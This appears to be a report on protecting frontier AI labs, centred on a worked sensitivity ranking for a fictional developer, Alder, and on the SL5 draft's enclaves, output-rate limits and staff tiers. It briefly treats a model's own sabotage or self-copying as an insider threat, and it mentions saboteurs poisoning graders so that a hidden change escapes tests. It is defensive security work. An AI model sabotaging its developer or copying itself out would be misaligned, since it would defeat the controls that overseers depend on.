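A shortage of high-bandwidth memory can spread to ordinary memory, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make both and can shift production between them. Servers like the K2 Team's have about 1.6 terabytes of ordinary memory each, so a new site with 5,000 of them would need about 8,000 terabytes. A laboratory with long-term contracts may get this memory without much delay, but one that buys it only when needed could have accelerators it can't use until the memory arrives.

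A shortage mostly delays new machines, since existing ones keep running until they fail. If 2 per cent of a laboratory's 40,000 accelerators failed each year, it would need 800 replacements a year, and 400 spares would last six months. Even with factory capacity available, an accelerator takes months to make. Epoch AI estimates that processors are fabricated about 16 weeks before shipment and packaged about eight weeks before. If someone discovered that processors had been tampered with during fabrication, about four months of later production could already contain the same alteration, so replacements from that factory might be no safer.

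### Physical attacks

An attacker can disable a data centre without getting into its computers. Guo and Tomlinson note that service can be stopped by attacks on power and cooling equipment, much of which often stands outdoors. IAPS expects energy and permit problems to push many Western companies to build new sites abroad, where it considers them especially vulnerable. An assessor should therefore rate the same transformer as more sensitive at a site with weaker protection and longer delivery times.

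Spare equipment helps only if one event can't destroy it along with the original. Suppose a site has four cooling units and needs three. Losing one does no harm, but a fire that destroyed two adjacent units would leave two-thirds of the cooling the site needs, and the operator would have to shut down about a third of the accelerators. Spacing the units apart would protect the site better than adding a fifth beside them.

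If a whole site were damaged, copies of the weights at another site would survive, but a training run could resume only if the laboratory also had a recent checkpoint and enough accelerators there. An evacuation also creates a risk of theft, because storage drives may be left unguarded. Encrypting the drives and keeping the keys elsewhere would stop an intruder from reading the models on them.

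## A worked assessment of one laboratory, from ranking to protection

Alder is a fictional AI developer with 1,200 staff. Its newest model takes up one terabyte, is a month from the end of training and can already do much of an AI researcher's work. Alder plans to use it internally for six months and then release it. The company trains its models at two sites, each with 40,000 accelerators, and the sites exchange full model updates over a fibre link. Alder also offers an older model to the public, running it on 1,000 servers rented from a cloud company. One identity system holds all of Alder's accounts, and one management network reaches the servers at both training sites.

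### Twelve components

The judgements in this table, and all the scores that follow, are illustrative.

| Component | Help to a rival's progress | Opening for further compromise | Property most at stake | Replaceability | Exposure | Scope of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights and late checkpoints | Very high | Low | Confidentiality | None after a theft | Six stored copies; 200 staff use restricted tools | One model |
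| Training recipe and experiment results | Very high | Low | Confidentiality | None after a theft | 400 staff, plus documents and chat | All later models |
| Practice tasks and graders | High | Moderate | Integrity | Weeks of retraining | 150 staff and several contractors | Models trained with them |
| Training data store | Low | Moderate | Integrity | Easy to restore, slow to retrain | Anyone who publishes web text | Models trained on it |
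| Test questions and reference results | Moderate | Moderate, as false ones can hide other changes | Integrity | Days | 80 staff | Release decisions |
| Build and signing system | None | Very high | Integrity | Days | 15 administrators | Every machine that accepts its signature |
| Identity system | None | Very high | Integrity | Days | Ten administrators; all staff log in | Almost everything |
| Key service | None | High | Confidentiality | Hours, with a backup | Six administrators | Every encrypted copy |
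| Management network | None | High | Integrity and availability | Weeks | 40 administrators | Both training sites |
| Link between the sites | High during training | High | Confidentiality | Months | Fibre across public land | The model in training |
| Rented serving fleet | Low | Moderate | Confidentiality | Days | The cloud company's staff and other customers | The older model and users' conversations |
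| Power and cooling plant | None | Low | Availability | A year or more | Contractors; equipment outdoors | One site |

Late checkpoints share a row with the weights because each is what the Foundation for American Innovation calls "a portable copy of the model". The rented fleet has the most unusual exposure. Feldman (2026) points out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company can rent the server next door instead of hacking Silicon Valley.

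Exposure affects how likely a compromise is, so it does not count towards the scores below. Alder needs it later, when it chooses protections.

### Ranking them for three adversaries

Each score is a component's sensitivity, meaning the extra harm a given adversary could do after compromising it.

The first adversary is a rival state with ample computing power that wants to catch up. Suppose theft of the unreleased weights would do 1,000 units of harm, theft of the recipe 800, and theft of the practice tasks and graders 300. Theft of the older model would do only 100, because distillation already gives the state much of that model's ability. Theft of the test material would do 50, and theft of the training data 10.

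Five other components matter to the state mainly because they lead to these assets. For each component, the table gives the chance that an intruder who controls it would reach the weights, the recipe and the tasks.

| Component | Weights | Recipe | Tasks and graders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | 60% | 80% | 80% | 1,480 |
| Build and signing system | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1,050 |
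| Link between the sites | 90% | 0% | 0% | 900 |
| Management network | 40% | 20% | 20% | 620 |
| Key service | 50% | 0% | 0% | 500 |

The identity system's score, for example, is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 800 + 0.8 × 300. Adding the terms is accurate only if the assets are worth as much together as they are separately. Someone with the weights could work out part of the recipe, so the scores for the identity and build systems are somewhat too high.

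The second adversary is a saboteur who wants to delay Alder or secretly alter its models. Suppose a hidden alteration would do 1,000 units of harm and each lost month of work would do 100. Control of the build system might give the saboteur a 60 per cent chance of making a hidden alteration and lose Alder two months to repairs, for an expected harm of 800 units. Control of the graders might give a 40 per cent chance and lose Alder one month, for 500 units. Wrecking one site's power plant would not alter the models, but Alder would lose half its computing for a year, equivalent to six months of work, or 600 units.

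The third is a criminal group that wants money, either from a ransom or from selling what it steals. If it has a 20 per cent chance of selling to the rival state, each component's score starts at a fifth of its score for the state. We then add the direct losses from ransom, outages and leaked conversations. Suppose these are 400 units each for the identity system and the rented fleet, 250 for the management network, 200 each for the key service and the power plant, 100 for the build system, and 50 or less for each of the rest.

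| Component | Rival state | Saboteur | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | 1st (1,480) | 2nd (700) | 1st (696) |
| Build and signing system | 2nd (1,050) | 1st (800) | 4th (310) |
| Unreleased weights | 3rd (1,000) | 6th (350) | 6th (250) |
| Link between the sites | 4th (900) | 8th (250) | 9th (180) |
| Training recipe and results | 5th (800) | 12th (20) | 8th (190) |
| Management network | 6th (620) | 5th (400) | 3rd (374) |
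| Key service | 7th (500) | 9th (200) | 5th (300) |
| Practice tasks and graders | 8th (300) | 4th (500) | 10th (80) |
| Rented serving fleet | 9th (100) | 11th (100) | 2nd (420) |
| Test questions and reference results | 10th (50) | 10th (150) | 11th (20) |
| Training data store | 11th (10) | 7th (300) | 12th (12) |
| Power and cooling plant | 12th (0) | 3rd (600) | 7th (200) |

The identity system and the build system rank near the top for all three adversaries, although neither contains anything that would help someone train a model. The weights and the management network never rank below sixth. The power plant, the recipe and the rented fleet change rank the most between adversaries. The recipe is fifth for the state and last for the saboteur, who gains almost nothing by altering a document that researchers would soon correct.

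The exact order is not very reliable. If each score could be twice as high or half as high, the top five components in the state's ranking are indistinguishable, and Alder should treat them as one group. The large changes in rank would remain even if the errors were much bigger. For example, no plausible correction would make the power plant useful to a state that only wants to copy Alder's work.

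The identity system also ranks so high because Alder chose to use one system for everything. If the weights had separate accounts and an intruder in the main system had only a 5 per cent chance of reaching them, the main system's score for the state would fall from 1,480 to 930.

### One changed assumption

Suppose another developer now releases an equally capable model for anyone to download, but publishes nothing about its training. Alder's unreleased weights might then be worth 50 units to the rival state instead of 1,000.

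| Component | Score before | Score after | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | 1,480 | 910 | 1st, unchanged |
| Training recipe and results | 800 | 800 | 5th to 2nd |
| Build and signing system | 1,050 | 575 | 2nd to 3rd |
| Practice tasks and graders | 300 | 300 | 8th to 4th |
| Management network | 620 | 240 | 6th to 5th |
| Unreleased weights | 1,000 | 50 | 3rd to joint 6th |
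| Link between the sites | 900 | 45 | 4th to 8th |
| Key service | 500 | 25 | 7th to 9th |

Everything that protected only the weights drops in the ranking along with them. The saboteur's ranking barely changes, because an altered model would still harm the people who used it. Alder could therefore relax the secrecy of the weights but would still have to protect them from tampering.

### What the SL5 draft would protect

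A ranking does not specify protections. The most detailed public attempt to specify them for a laboratory like Alder is the SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading laboratories. The draft is written mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research, where a model's value comes more from internal research than from customers.

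The draft lists four kinds of critical asset:

- "covered models", which are those whose abilities pass a threshold the laboratory sets
- AI research and software that could help an adversary develop similar abilities
- inputs, which someone could use to poison a model
- outputs, which someone could use to distil or reverse engineer one

Seven of Alder's components hold or carry assets of these kinds. The draft's list omits the identity system, the build system, the management network, the key service and the power plant, although two of them top Alder's ranking. The draft's detailed controls protect several of these five, but a laboratory that copied only the list would have to add them.

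The covered models get the strictest protection. Alder would put the new model's weights in a weight enclave, a small isolated network in a single building. Only work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training, running or examining the model, would take place there. Staff could not write code interactively inside the enclave, because every program would have to be tested and signed first. A larger network with no outside connections would surround the enclaves. Researchers would work in this network, and the model's own experiments would run there in confined environments.

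This would lower several of Alder's scores. An attacker who controlled the ordinary identity system would no longer have easy access to the weights, and the fibre link could no longer carry full updates between enclaves. The system that signs code for the enclave would become more sensitive, since a malicious program with a valid signature could run beside the weights. The recipe would stay in the larger network, where hundreds of people need it.

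### How narrow the way out should be

The enclave's last defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled the number, but Alder can estimate one. If copying its one-terabyte model should take at least a year, the limit is:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 0.25 megabits per second

At about 4.5 bytes a token, that leaves room for roughly 7,000 tokens a second. If each copy of the model working as a researcher wrote 50 tokens a second, 140 copies could send out everything they wrote. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, the same limit would be enough for 1,400 copies. They also suggest having the strong model send out only experiment plans, which weaker models outside would carry out.

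Quantising the model to a quarter of its size would cut the year to three months. The approach also works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, a limitation noted in the draft. A laboratory with a small model and tens of thousands of automated researchers would need a different defence.

### Five tiers of staff

Ten administrators could misuse Alder's most sensitive system without breaking into anything. The draft assigns every post one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the access it gives to covered models and security-critical infrastructure. The posts below are illustrative.

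| Tier | Example at Alder | Obligations and checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Marketing staff | Confidentiality agreement; new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Engineer on the public service | Confidentiality agreement; periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Researcher who uses the model through restricted tools | Must report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Administrator of the identity system | Interviews with the person and their referees; must give notice of travel |
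| SenL-5 | Custodian of the weights | Intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving; new screening every 13 months |

Only people at SenL-5 could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present. If a secure area needs staff around the clock, keeping two people there takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time custodians before allowing for holidays and illness. Alder would need such a team at each site.

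The tier criteria leave a gap. A researcher who knew the whole training recipe but never used a covered model could fall into a low tier, even though the recipe belongs to the state's top group. Alder should assign tiers from its own ranking and could use the insight security levels of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues for the recipe.

### Urgent and sensitive are different things

The draft's first version covers only protections that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, new hardware and trained staff. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if these protections are already in place.

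How soon Alder has to start on a protection depends on its lead time:

latest start = date needed − lead time

The table assumes that Alder wants SL5 by January 2029. The lead times are illustrative.

| Protection | Main component protected | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators with the required security features | Unreleased weights | 3 years | January 2026 |
| Secure buildings | Weights and recipe | 2 years | January 2027 |
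| Vetted custodians | Weights and key service | 1 year | January 2028 |
| Stronger logins for administrators | Identity system | 1 month | December 2028 |

In December 2026, Alder is already late to protect the accelerators, because it cannot add their security features after buying them. The identity system is Alder's most sensitive component, but its protection has the latest start date. Alder should still install stronger logins before 2028, because they reduce the risk immediately. Given these start dates, Alder should also order the slow items now, even if they protect less sensitive components.

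Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they ranked AI security projects by both importance and cost-effectiveness. Only two of the six most cost-effective projects were also among the ten most important. Confidential computing was one of the ten most important projects but not one of the six most cost-effective.

Real laboratories seem to be far from SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from December in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Level 3 security would keep out criminal groups but could not reliably stop state hackers. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the task force's view that SL5 requires large departures from current practice.

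Work on closing the gap has begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a roadmap to SL5 among the group's main deliverables. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading laboratories. The agenda of a July workshop held by NIST (2026) included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3. That standard may be more useful to a laboratory that has not yet reached SL3.

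### What the draft would cost, and what it leaves open

The most serious drawback for Alder that Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge is that it might no longer be able to train a model across both sites, since full updates would have to travel on encrypted drives. A three-month run would take about six months at one site. Alder could still train a second model at the other site, but its best model would arrive later.

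The link is worth 900 units to the rival state by the scores above. Whether removing it justifies a three-month delay depends on how much a unit is worth in money or lives, which a ranking does not measure. The delay might be unnecessary if encryption could make the link safe enough, but the draft does not establish whether it could.

Daily work would become harder too. The secure areas would have no windows, wireless devices, cameras or video calls. Shielded racks would guard against side-channel attacks. The draft's rules for these areas come from the rules for rooms that hold American intelligence secrets.

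Several open questions bear directly on Alder's ranking:

- **Vetting:** Private employers may be unable to check staff well enough without government help. If so, people remain a weak point however good the technology is. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely an employer can monitor its staff.
- **Isolation:** Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The answer affects both the cost and how many technicians can get near the weights.
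- **Certification:** A laboratory's own security chief would approve its secure areas. The draft asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.
- **The model itself:** Like the EU code, the draft counts sabotage or self-copying by a model as an insider threat. It has no specific measures against this yet, and Alder's new model is exactly the kind that could matter here.

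### RAND's smaller design

The SL5 draft surrounds a working research laboratory with strong controls, whereas RAND's design for secure inference data centres removes every feature that isn't needed to run a finished model. This leaves fewer parts to trust. If a system had 40 trusted parts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that exposed the weights, the chance of at least one such flaw would be 33 per cent. With five parts, it would be about 5 per cent.

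Two established security models explain why the site's one-way data diodes help, according to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026). In the first, a system that cannot send information out keeps its secrets even after an intruder takes it over. In the second, less trusted systems cannot corrupt a trusted one if they cannot send it information. A firewall guarantees neither, because an intruder who finds a flaw in its software can change its rules.

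A model that answers questions must receive input and send output, so no single diode can give both guarantees for the whole site. RAND therefore uses formally verified protocols, which engineers have mathematically proved to meet their specification, to control what passes between the site's separate parts. A proof covers only what the specification includes, and it would not detect a false assumption about the hardware.

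Alder could use such a site to run its finished model on a narrow set of sensitive tasks. It could not train the next model there, and the fixed software would frustrate researchers who change their tools every day. Alder could combine the two designs by training in an SL5 enclave and using a RAND-style site for its most sensitive internal work. The transfer between them would then be another sensitive component on Alder's list.

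### Short lists and long lists

Suppose Alder's managers decide to protect only the unreleased weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* against drawing conclusions about a company from one part of it. They call this an "abstraction error" and recommend that auditors examine a company's models, hardware and decision-making.

Two of their examples apply to Alder. Auditors may examine the best-known model and miss a riskier one elsewhere, such as an internal version with more permissions or a copy at a customer's site. They may also find that the public service is well protected and overlook weak protection for stored weights and research records. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

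Parts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Control of the graders alone would score 500, and control of the reference results alone would score 150. A saboteur who controlled both could train a change into the model and hide it from the tests. If that raised the chance of a hidden alteration from 40 to 80 per cent, the pair would score 1,050, far more than the 650 they would total separately.

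Brundage and colleagues argue from examples and have not measured how often such errors occur. They also address what auditors should examine, which is a broader question than what deserves the strictest protection.

A longer list leaves fewer people to protect each component. If Alder has 60 security staff, it can assign five to each component on a list of 12, but only one to every two components on a list of 120. Every addition also brings more approvals, and staff who face constant obstacles look for ways around them. The SL5 draft's list could grow quickly because it includes outputs. At the limit calculated above, an enclave could send out 600 million tokens a day, too many to review by hand.

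Alder can avoid most of both problems by keeping a full inventory but giving only a few items the strictest protection. The inventory lets assessors trace routes from neglected systems to important ones. Besides the weights and the recipe, the short list should include the few systems that many routes pass through, which at Alder are the identity and build systems. The remaining components still need ordinary protection, since an attacker who sees the defences will choose whichever target offers the best return.

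### When Alder should rank again

An assessment can be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse when any of them no longer holds. Alder's ranking depends on conditions that will change, since the training run ends in a month and the model's release is planned.

| Event | Effect on the ranking |
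|---|---|
| The training run ends | The link stops carrying updates, so its score for the state falls from 900 to almost nothing until the next run |
| The new model moves to the rented fleet | The fleet holds Alder's best weights and joins the top group for the state |
| A rival state gains or loses access to chips | The recipe, tasks and graders become more or less sensitive |
| Alder changes a shared system | Components that depended on it, or led to other assets through it, need new scores |
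| Alder discovers a theft | The thief starts from a stronger position, so a key becomes far more sensitive if they already have the encrypted file |
| A model gains a dangerous new ability | Its weights rise for every adversary who could use that ability |

Brundage and colleagues would also check things more often the faster they change. They suggest reviewing governance and security practices once or twice a year, reviewing major events such as training runs and releases when they happen, and monitoring software settings continuously. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

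Alder could set its own threshold for redoing the ranking. It might rescore a component whenever one of the listed events affects it, and redo the whole ranking if any score changes by a factor of three or more. The free release of an equally capable model, which cut the score for the weights to a twentieth, would meet that threshold, but a new supplier of network cables would not. Alder should also redo the ranking every six months even if nothing seems to have changed, because a rival's progress and an undetected theft would not appear in its own records.
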